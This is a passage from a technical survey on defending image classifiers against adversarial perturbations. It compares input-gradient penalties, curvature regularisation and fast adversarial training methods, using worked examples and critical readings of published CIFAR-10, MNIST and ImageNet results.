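Lyu and colleagues never computed the penalty in training, despite the paper's title. For each image they computed g, formed δ from the formula, and trained the network on x + δ. This roughly doubled the training time, as a single PGD step does. Minimising ‖g‖_q explicitly would have required differentiating the gradient again with respect to the weights, which the next section covers.

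The shortcut still gives nearly the right weight update, because updating the weights on x + δ with δ held fixed is, to first order, the same as updating them for L + ε‖g‖_q. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles made this connection in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016). They concluded that Lyu and colleagues had in effect trained on adversarial examples, and that doing so optimises a loss with a gradient penalty.

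How good the approximation is depends on the budget. Linear regression with a single output is a useful check because Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the exact worst-case squared error for weights w:

(|error on the clean input| + ε × dual norm of w)²

Suppose a linear regression model has weights (3, −4), a clean error of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The worst-case loss is (0.5 + 0.7)² = 1.44, while the clean loss plus the penalty is 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.95. With a budget of 0.01, the two figures are almost the same, at 0.325 and 0.32. With one output, the exact problem is convex and has no inner maximum left to solve. Lyu and colleagues described even linear regression as hard to solve exactly, but they were considering a model with several outputs.

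*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* bounds the error of Lyu's formula for deep networks with an ℓ2 budget, assuming that the loss is convex near the image. The formula uses the gradient at the image x, whereas the true worst perturbation δ points along the gradient at the perturbed image, x + δ. The two perturbations differ by less than Kε, where K is twice the budget times the curvature of the loss, divided by the size of the gradient. The formula is therefore accurate when the budget is small and the loss has little curvature. When the curvature is high, a single step can miss the worst perturbation entirely, and training on such steps can fail.

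Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed that Lyu's group had never compared the penalty with training on perturbed images, so they ran the experiment. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with explicit ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, with one-step attacks and with seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. They then attacked the networks with PGD. For each norm, the penalty and training with the matching one-step attack gave almost the same results at every strength, and all these methods had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of the brightness range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two defences are equivalent against small perturbations, but much weaker evidence that they are equivalent against perturbations of the usual size.

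It also weakens the case for p = 2. Once the budgets were rescaled, networks trained with the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties were almost indistinguishable. If the entries of the gradient behave roughly like independent random numbers of similar size, the two norms are proportional, so lowering one lowers the other.

Later papers extend the link between attacks and penalties. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result for two-class problems, where the penalty measures a kind of length of the decision boundary instead of the size of a gradient. *UniGame* (2025) repeats the first-order derivation for a multimodal model, where the attacker perturbs the model's internal representation instead of the pixels.

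### A penalty that depends on the image

Logistic regression shows how this penalty differs from the older practice of penalising large weights. Let P be the probability that the model gives the correct label, and w the weights that favour that label. The loss is −log P, its gradient with respect to the pixels is −(1−P)w, and the ℓ∞ penalty is

ε · (1−P) · ‖w‖_1

At P = 0.5 the penalty is half of ε‖w‖_1, and at P = 0.99 it is a hundredth, whereas a weight penalty stays the same however confident the model is. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out this difference. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 weight penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer kept the network's training error above 5%. Lyu and colleagues also concluded that the method regularises most where the network does badly.

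Lyu and colleagues also magnified the p = 2 perturbations of MNIST digits tenfold and found that the changes were visually meaningful: part of a 2 disappeared and left something like a 7, a 3 gained strokes and approached an 8, and a 6 turned towards a 5. The gradient weakens the features of the correct digit and strengthens those of the digit the network most nearly confuses with it. They thought that this was why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since a change that makes a digit more like an 8 does so for any classifier. They also suggested that confidently recognised digits stay clear because the network's error on them is small. That doesn't follow from their formula, because although the loss rises less for a confident prediction, every perturbation is scaled to length ε however small the gradient is.

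### The comparison with Gaussian noise

Lyu and colleagues offered a further reason to prefer p = 2: that training with it resembles averaging the loss over random noise. The argument uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to every pixel raises the average loss by about (ε²/2) times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. The worst-case perturbation raises the loss by ε‖g‖_2 plus a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ. To compare the two, they

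1. replaced H in the second-order term with the outer product ggᵀ, the matrix whose entries are g_i·g_j;
2. worked out that the term then equals (ε²/2) times the trace of ggᵀ;
3. replaced ggᵀ with H again, which gives the noise term.

The replacement relies on a lemma that is correct as algebra. If the loss is −log P, the outer product equals one part of the Hessian, the part that remains when one ignores the curvature of P itself as a function of the pixels. But the part left out can be most of the Hessian. In logistic regression both matrices are multiples of wwᵀ, with these factors:

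| P | Hessian: P(1−P) | Outer product: (1−P)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

For P below 1, the two agree only at P = 1/2. At P = 0.99, the outer product is 99 times too small, and a well-trained digit classifier is at least that confident about most images.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, examined the same substitution for derivatives with respect to a network's weights, where it is common. They called it technically correct but found that it lacks the guarantee such approximations usually have. In the usual version, the omitted part is multiplied by the model's errors and vanishes as the fit improves. Here the multiplier is 1/P, the slope of the logarithm, which is still 1 when the fit is perfect. *New insights and perspectives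 on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls the outer product "at best, a questionable choice" as a measure of curvature. Averaging the outer product over both possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, fixes the problem. In logistic regression this gives P(1−P)² + (1−P)P² = P(1−P), the correct factor. The averaged matrix is the Fisher information, which some of the Riemannian methods use as their metric.

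In logistic regression, the final formula is correct despite two errors in the derivation. Step 1 introduces the outer product and step 3 drops it, and these errors cancel because the loss curves only along w. With several classes they don't cancel, because the loss curves in several directions and the trace sums the curvature over all of them, while the perturbation moves along only one.

Training on worst-case perturbations differs considerably from training on noise, even where the second-order terms match. Worst-case training adds a first-order term, ε‖g‖_2, which is usually larger than the second-order term when ε is small. Under noise, the first-order effects average to zero. Noise with standard deviation ε in each pixel is also about 28 times as long as a perturbation of length ε for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

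### Test errors on clean images

Lyu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. All the networks in this table also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The figures are error rates on clean test images. The 0.84% figure comes from Goodfellow and colleagues.

| Data | Network | Ordinary training | p = ∞ | p = 2 |
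|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Maxout | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| MNIST | Convolutional Maxout | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 40,000 training images | Small convolutional Maxout | 14.05% | not tested | 13.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images | Small convolutional Maxout | 12.93% | not tested | 12.28% |

The error fell in every comparison. A simpler network of sigmoid units, an older and more strongly nonlinear design, made 93 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images after training with p = 2. The ordinary Maxout network made 94. Lyu and colleagues chose the MNIST budget, ε = 1, from four candidates using the sigmoid network and did not retune it for Maxout.

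The gains on MNIST are small in absolute terms, with the convolutional network going from 45 errors to 39. Chance alone can produce a difference of six errors. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained one adversarial Maxout network five times with different random seeds, four runs made 77 errors and one made 83. The fall from 94 errors to 78 is more convincing, but it does not show that p = 2 is better, because Goodfellow and colleagues had by then reached an average error rate of 0.782% with p = ∞ by using a larger network and a different stopping rule.

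The comparison of norms was also uneven. In the convolutional test the ℓ∞ budget was 0.1, which by Simon-Gabriel's scaling corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 2.8, but the actual ℓ2 budget was 1. The two versions therefore differed in strength as well as in norm, and their results differed by two images.

A paper from the same month points the other way. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the same steps for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and also trained only on perturbed images. They collected adversarial examples that an ordinary network got entirely wrong, 1,203 from MNIST and 1,712 from CIFAR-10, and tested the newly trained networks on them:

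| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST collected | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| ℓ2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

ℓ∞ is best in every column. The collected examples were made for another network, so they are weak evidence of how the new networks would do against attacks aimed at them. All three kinds of training improved clean accuracy on both datasets, which supports Lyu's main result. Mądry and colleagues, however, later lost about eight points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. The most likely explanation is that weak one-step perturbations act as a kind of data augmentation, while strong attacks force the network to give up features it would otherwise use.

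### Noise as a test of robustness

To measure robustness, Lyu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images. These are the error rates at three standard deviations of the noise:

| Data and network | Training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Maxout | Ordinary | 0.94% | 1.14% | 2.42% |
| MNIST, Maxout | p = 2 | 0.78% | 0.83% | 1.29% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 0.45% | 0.76% | 20.17% |
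| MNIST, convolutional | p = 2 | 0.39% | 0.44% | 14.36% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Ordinary | 13.08% | 13.37% | 16.88% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | p = 2 | 12.28% | 12.81% | 16.80% |

(The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a slightly higher error here than in the earlier table, 13.08% against 12.93%, and the paper does not explain why.)

The method made the MNIST networks more tolerant of noise. It cut the plain Maxout network's error at a noise level of 0.3 by almost half. With or without the method, the convolutional network was the most accurate on clean digits and by far the worst under heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, the benefit had almost disappeared at a noise level of 0.3.

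No one tested these networks with adversarial attacks. Lyu and colleagues justified their noise test by citing *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which relates robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations. But in that paper's example, a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstands random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial perturbation that defeats it. In Lyu's test, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 typically moves an MNIST image by 8.4 in total but by only about 0.3 along the gradient, whereas the training perturbations had moved it by 1 in that direction.

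Goodfellow and colleagues ran the missing white-box test on their own networks. Their Maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Two control networks, trained with random noise of the same size per pixel, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. FGSM is a weak attack, so a stronger one would probably raise the 17.9% error rate, but the control shows that training with noise does not by itself make a network resistant to attack. Lyu's networks were trained on gradient perturbations, so they may well have resisted FGSM too, but the published results don't show whether they did.

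Noise tests do provide some information about attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains that, for a linear model, the error rate on noisy copies of an image determines the distance to the nearest misclassified point. If the error rate is 1% under noise with standard deviation 0.1, that point is 0.23 away. Ford and colleagues found that neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come close to this relation, and that adversarial training improves robustness to both noise and attacks.

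Lyu's training perturbations have length 1. By the formula, a linear model has no errors within that distance of an image only if it misclassifies fewer than one in 10²³ noisy copies of the image at standard deviation 0.1, or fewer than about one in 2,300 at 0.3. Average error rates such as 0.83% and 1.29% do not show how many test images meet this condition.

### Rare in nature, easy to find

Lyu and colleagues concluded by arguing that the danger of adversarial examples is exaggerated. They modelled natural variation as Gaussian noise and assumed that a short step changes the network's answer in only one direction, or a few. Noise with the same overall length as that step would change the answer only if it happened to move √d standard deviations in such a direction, where d is the number of pixels. For MNIST that is 28 standard deviations, which practically never happens.

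They checked the idea on linear digit classifiers with three strengths of weight penalty. For each training image, they searched along the gradient for the shortest step that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and used the distribution of step lengths to predict the error under noise. For the classifier with the lightest penalty, the predicted error was 12.12% at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, close to the measured 11.99%. At 0.3, the prediction was much too low, at 25.47% against a measured 40.07%. Noise at 0.01, too faint to see, added 0.01 to 0.07 percentage points to the measured errors. They concluded that the warnings about adversarial examples were "somewhat over cautious", because such inputs seldom occur naturally.

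Their own measurements show why this offers no protection against an attacker. In the same lightly penalised classifier, the shortest successful step along the gradient had an average length of 0.27. Noise of 0.01 in each of 784 pixels has a length of 0.28. A change of about this size adds 0.07 percentage points to the error if its direction is random, but if it follows the gradient, the classifier gets roughly half of the images it had classified correctly wrong. The low natural frequency matters for a system that nobody has a reason to deceive, such as one that transcribes old parish registers, but someone who wants a cheque misread can compute the direction with a single backward pass.

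## Penalising the input gradient directly

Lyu and colleagues derived a gradient penalty but trained on perturbed images instead of computing it. The penalty is harder to compute because the input gradient g already comes from a backward pass, and training also requires working out how g changes with each weight. Researchers have found several ways to do this, but in all of them the penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the training image, while an attacker can use any point within ε of it.

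### Double backpropagation

The oldest method comes from text recognition and predates the term "adversarial example" by two decades. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) introduced an algorithm called double backpropagation, which adds a term to the training loss that grows with the derivative with respect to the input. Drucker and Le Cun aimed to improve accuracy on new characters by making a network's output change little when the image of a character changed slightly. A year later, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) made the same argument for networks in general.

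Later papers usually write the training loss as L(x) + λ‖g‖², where the norm is ℓ2 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step runs as follows:

1. Run the image forward and compute the loss L.
2. Run a backward pass to the pixels, which gives g, and keep a record of every operation in it.
3. Add λ‖g‖² to L.
4. Run a second backward pass through the whole record, including the computation of g, to get the derivative with respect to the weights.
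5. Update the weights.

In a simple example of step 4, a model with one weight w predicts wx for a target y. Its loss is ½(wx − y)², so the input gradient is g = (wx − y)w. With w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, g is 2 and g² is 4. The derivative of g² with respect to w is 12, so a slightly smaller w lowers the penalty. At w = 1.9, g² is 2.92.

In a real network, this derivative involves one mixed second derivative for each pair of a weight and an input value. A network with a million weights has about three billion such pairs for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values. Training needs only the product of the table of these second derivatives with g, which the second backward pass computes without building the table.

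### DataGrad

Ororbia and colleagues obtained the same product from two ordinary weight gradients. Their framework, DataGrad, minimises

λ₀L₀ + λ₁R₁(g₁) + … + λₘRₘ(gₘ)

where each R is a penalty on the input gradient of some loss, possibly the loss of a secondary task. With a single penalty R on g, the procedure is:

1. Compute g.
2. Find the direction v in which R rises fastest. For the ℓ1 norm this is sign(g), and for the squared ℓ2 norm it is 2g.
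3. Move the image to x + φv, where φ is a small constant.
4. Compute the weight gradient at x and at x + φv.
5. Subtract the two and divide by φ.

In the one-weight model, v is 4. With φ = 0.01, the input moves from 1 to 1.04 and the weight gradient rises from 1 to 1.1232. Dividing the increase by φ gives 12.32, close to the exact value of 12.

With the ℓ1 norm, x + φv is an FGSM example. The full update is then (λ₀ − λ₁/φ) times the weight gradient on the clean image plus λ₁/φ times the weight gradient on the FGSM example. The framework therefore includes earlier methods as special cases. With λ₀ = 1, setting λ₁ = φ/2 gives equal weight to clean and attacked images, a case of the mixed loss that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and setting λ₁ = φ removes the clean image, as in Lyu's training. As with Lyu's formula, the equivalence holds only for small steps.

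Ororbia and colleagues tested DataGrad on MNIST with a network of three hidden layers. They attacked each network with its own one-step sign attack:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.99% | 49.06% | 10.83% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 98.41% | 71.69% | 30.05% |
| DataGrad, ℓ1 penalty on g | 98.83% | 94.41% | 83.74% |

The squared ℓ2 version did much worse. On adversarial examples made for the ordinary network at ε = 0.1, its best accuracy was 19.84%, against 94.27% for the ℓ1 version. This is probably because the step 2g shrinks along with the gradient, so the penalty has almost no effect on images the network already fits. With λ ten times larger and the network also trained to recognise rotations, the squared ℓ2 version reached 84.42%. All these attacks took a single step, so the results do not show how the networks would do against PGD.

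### Transferred attacks and clearer gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation with the squared ℓ2 penalty as a defence. They trained a small convolutional network on each of MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. For comparison, they trained some networks with FGSM at ε = 0.3 and others with defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened outputs of an earlier copy.

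At large budgets, the penalised networks did best against FGSM examples made for other networks. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in training. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made for them, and those examples fooled every other network about equally well. The paper's conclusion that the penalty helps at least as much as adversarial training therefore fits transferred attacks better than white-box ones. The paper also tested only single-step adversarial training. Combining the penalty with FGSM training gave the best white-box results on SVHN.

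They also tried two targeted attacks, which push the network towards a chosen wrong label. One was an iterated version of FGSM. The other, JSMA, changes one or two pixels at a time until the network gives that label. The images that fooled the penalised networks often looked like the chosen digit, so accuracy on the original labels was no longer a fair measure. In a small study, 11 people each looked at 30 such images and named the most plausible and second most plausible digit:

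| Answers | Ordinary | Distilled | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: chose the attacker's digit | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: chose the attacker's digit | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person named the attacker's digit as one of their two choices or found the image unrecognisable. The differences between the ordinary and penalised networks on this measure had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The study did not include an adversarially trained network.

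Ross and Doshi-Velez also plotted the gradients as images. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of penalised networks were smoother and showed more clearly which pixels would have to be lighter or darker to change the prediction. This is a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the study, because an attack along a gradient that follows the shape of a digit has to redraw the digit.

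### Finite differences and ImageNet

Double backpropagation slightly more than doubled Ross and Doshi-Velez's training time per batch, and the record of operations it needs grows with the network. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, avoided it by measuring the slope from two values of the loss. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used this estimate to train ImageNet networks:

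‖g‖ ≈ [L(x + hd) − L(x)] / h, where d = g/‖g‖

They squared the estimate and added it to the loss, with h = 0.01. An ordinary backward pass gives the direction d, which they then held constant. A second backward pass differentiates the two loss values with respect to the weights. To defend against ℓ∞ attacks, they replaced d with the signs of g scaled to length 1, which makes the penalty proportional to the squared ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10 networks the method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

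They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with PGD and three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Converted to accuracies, their CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ attack are:

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
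| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |

At 2/255 the stronger penalty comes within two points of the best PGD-trained network. At 8/255 it is almost 13 points behind, though its clean accuracy is seven points higher and it trained in less than half the time. Finlay and Oberman called the penalty competitive with adversarial training, which is fair for small perturbations. The gradient-free attack makes it unlikely that the robustness is only gradient masking, but the paper could not test against AutoAttack, which did not yet exist.

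For ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 with the ℓ2 version of the penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. By this measure, the stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy from 93.06% to 89.74% and raised accuracy at 2/255 from 9.79% to 47.21%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.07%. They had no time to train a PGD network for comparison, so the experiment shows that the method is practical on ImageNet, but not that it matches adversarial training there.

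### What the bounds require

Finlay and colleagues had estimated how far an image is from misclassification by dividing the rise in loss needed for an error by the size of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman made the estimate stricter by allowing for curvature. They measured the loss as the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct one, so that the answer is correct whenever the loss is below zero. An image is then safe from all perturbations up to ε if

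(−L(x) − ω(ε)) / (dual norm of g) ≥ ε

where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its linear approximation within ε.

Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the most likely wrong label 0.05, so L(x) is −0.85. With a dual norm of 10 and ω = 0.25, the left side is 0.06. This is larger than ε = 8/255, about 0.031, so the image is safe. If ω is 0.6, the left side falls to 0.025 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the gradient is the same.

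Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, which means the resulting bounds are not true guarantees. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, the estimated lower bound on robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.70%, but the attacks reduced accuracy to 41.31%.

### When a small gradient misleads

A gradient penalty can miss a rise in the loss close to the image, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the perturbation budget ε be 0.03, and let t be the change to a single pixel. The loss is 0.1 while t is between −0.01 and 0.01, and outside that range it rises by 100 per unit. At t = ±0.03 it reaches 0.1 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.1, and the probability of the correct label has fallen from 90% to 12%. The slope at t = 0 is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero and FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. The second derivative at t = 0 is also zero. Only a method that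 evaluates the loss some distance from the image can detect the rise.

The finite-difference penalty compares the loss at the input with the loss a short distance h away, and Finlay and Oberman argued that it therefore also discourages curvature. They found that ω fell in their penalised networks. But h = 0.01 is very short compared with an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image.

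Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much curvature matters when the loss is quadratic near the image. Let c be the rise in loss needed for an error and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

and exactly this length if g points along the direction of largest curvature. Take c = 1:

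| Gradient ‖g‖ | No curvature | ν = 4 | ν = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Without curvature, halving the gradient doubles the distance to an error. With a curvature of ν = 24, halving it increases the distance by less than 10%, and even reducing the gradient to zero would increase the distance to only 0.29.

The same group trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, continued its training on adversarial examples for 20 epochs, and found that the loss had much lower curvature around test images afterwards. The gap between weak and strong attacks also narrowed, since a single step finds almost the worst perturbation when the loss is nearly linear. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the retrained one had 61.0% and 56.9%.

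### Penalising curvature

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away and penalises the difference:

‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖² / h²

A network built from piecewise linear units has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so computing them exactly would be useless here. With a finite h, the comparison can span the kinks, as the one-dimensional example requires. The group chose directions z in which the loss tends to curve strongly, because it does so in only a few directions.

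| Network and test | Ordinary | CURE | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| 18 layers, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The attack uses 20 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. Most of the robustness of adversarial training appears without adversarial examples, which is good evidence that low curvature is a cause of robustness. The remaining gap of four to seven points suggests that there are other causes.

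Another approach penalises the error of the linear approximation itself. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) writes it as

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

In the one-dimensional example, this is 2 at the edge of the budget, although g is zero. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) searches for the δ within the budget where the error is largest and trains the network to reduce that error. The paper reports training five times faster than ordinary adversarial training, with state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, describe the method as needing computation comparable to PGD training, because the search is an attack with several steps. The speed-up depends on how many steps each method takes.

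Both approaches kept most of their robust accuracy when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published CIFAR-10 models. The larger CURE network fell from 41.4% to 38.5%, and the local-linearization network stayed at its reported figure of about 52.8%. The evidence for the early penalties on the gradient alone is weaker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that such methods had either not given significant robustness on complex datasets or not been tested extensively, and Ross and Doshi-Velez's own white-box results had already suggested limited robustness.

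### Catastrophic overfitting

Curvature can also make single-step adversarial training fail. FGSM training minimises the loss at one point, x + ε·sign(g), which is the worst point in the budget only if the loss is close to linear. A network can meet this objective with a curved loss that is low at that point and high elsewhere in the budget, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked catastrophic overfitting while training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. For more than twenty epochs, the losses under FGSM and PGD differed by at most 5%. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring training only with FGSM would have seen a sudden improvement. Robust overfitting, by contrast, lowers robust accuracy gradually, and much of that accuracy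 remains.

The danger grows quickly with the perturbation budget. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with FGSM has 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but 0% at 8/255.

An early remedy was to start the FGSM step from a random point in the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute its benefit to a shorter average perturbation, about 7/255 per pixel, because the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The inventors of the random start thought it worked by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training example to a corner of the allowed box, where each pixel changes by exactly ε, and robust accuracy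 barely changed (50.64% compared with 50.48%). Neither the random start nor the shorter step fixes the underlying problem. The random start extends the range in which training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy is zero again.

### GradAlign and later remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then addressed the bending directly. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated, and it dropped sharply when catastrophic overfitting set in. Their method, GradAlign, adds this penalty to FGSM training:

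λ · (1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))), with η drawn at random from the budget

GradAlign keeps the FGSM step a good approximation of the worst perturbation, and training on the FGSM examples then makes the network robust. It does not make the loss flat, because the cosine ignores the length of the gradients. Among the fast methods compared, only GradAlign avoided the collapse at large budgets, and its robustness came close to that of ten-step PGD training. The tests used 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts. GradAlign penalises a function of the gradient, so it brings back double backpropagation and makes FGSM training about three times slower.

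Later work tried to avoid that extra training time. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) aligned the network's output scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. Keeping only the noise on the image, without the alignment, also prevented the collapse. *SORA* (2026) describes other families of remedies, including methods that adapt the step size to each image. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* changes the norm that shapes the step and adds no noise. At 8/255, its method has 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, so it prevents the collapse, but PGD overstated its robustness by about nine points.

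Researchers still disagree about why the bending starts. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features shared between classes when the collapse happens. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to recognise and respond to. These accounts may be compatible, since a network that can identify the class from the perturbation can rely less on the image itself.

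### Jacobian and alignment penalties

A related group of penalties acts on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The loss gradient g can be small because the network is confident, even when its scores react strongly to the pixels, but the Jacobian of the scores is still large in that case. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) penalised the sum of the squared entries of a Jacobian to make a network's internal features more stable. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined a Jacobian penalty with one on selected parts of the input gradient, and reported better resistance to transferred attacks.

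*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which limits how fast any single output can change. It estimates this length without building the matrix. The penalty improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, but the robustness tests used FGSM and PGD, which provide weak evidence of robustness for a method that changes the gradients.

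The problem is clearer in *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025), which changes the gradient's direction rather than its size. It trains the network so that, at the input and in several layers, the gradient points in the same direction as the values it is taken with respect to. If the input gradient is parallel to the image x, a small perturbation at right angles to x does not change the loss, to first order. Perturbations along x only brighten or darken the picture, which Lin and colleagues regard as mostly harmless.

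These are some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies, measured on images that all the compared networks classify correctly before any attack. APGD is the improved version of PGD that AutoAttack uses, and targeted APGD tries to make the network predict a specific wrong label.

| Attack | Ordinary | PGD training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 8.13% | 27.9% | 57.25% |
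| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

The AutoAttack row cannot be right if the budgets were the same. AutoAttack includes APGD, so an ordinary network with 0.12% accuracy under APGD cannot have 86.34% under AutoAttack. For the same reason, DeepDefense's AutoAttack accuracy could be no higher than the roughly 19% it has under the targeted attack, where PGD training does better. DeepDefense's accuracy is also 17 points lower against a black-box attack than against white-box PGD, a symptom of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues.

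The alignment carries over poorly to new images. Its cosine is about 0.93 on the training set but only 0.54 on test images, and at 0.54 the component of the gradient perpendicular to the image is still 84% as long as the gradient itself. Lin and colleagues describe no adaptive attack. An obvious one would start from many random points and maximise a loss on the differences between class scores, so that it did not depend on the gradient the defence trains the model to have.

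## A gradient penalty that nearly matches adversarial training on ImageNet

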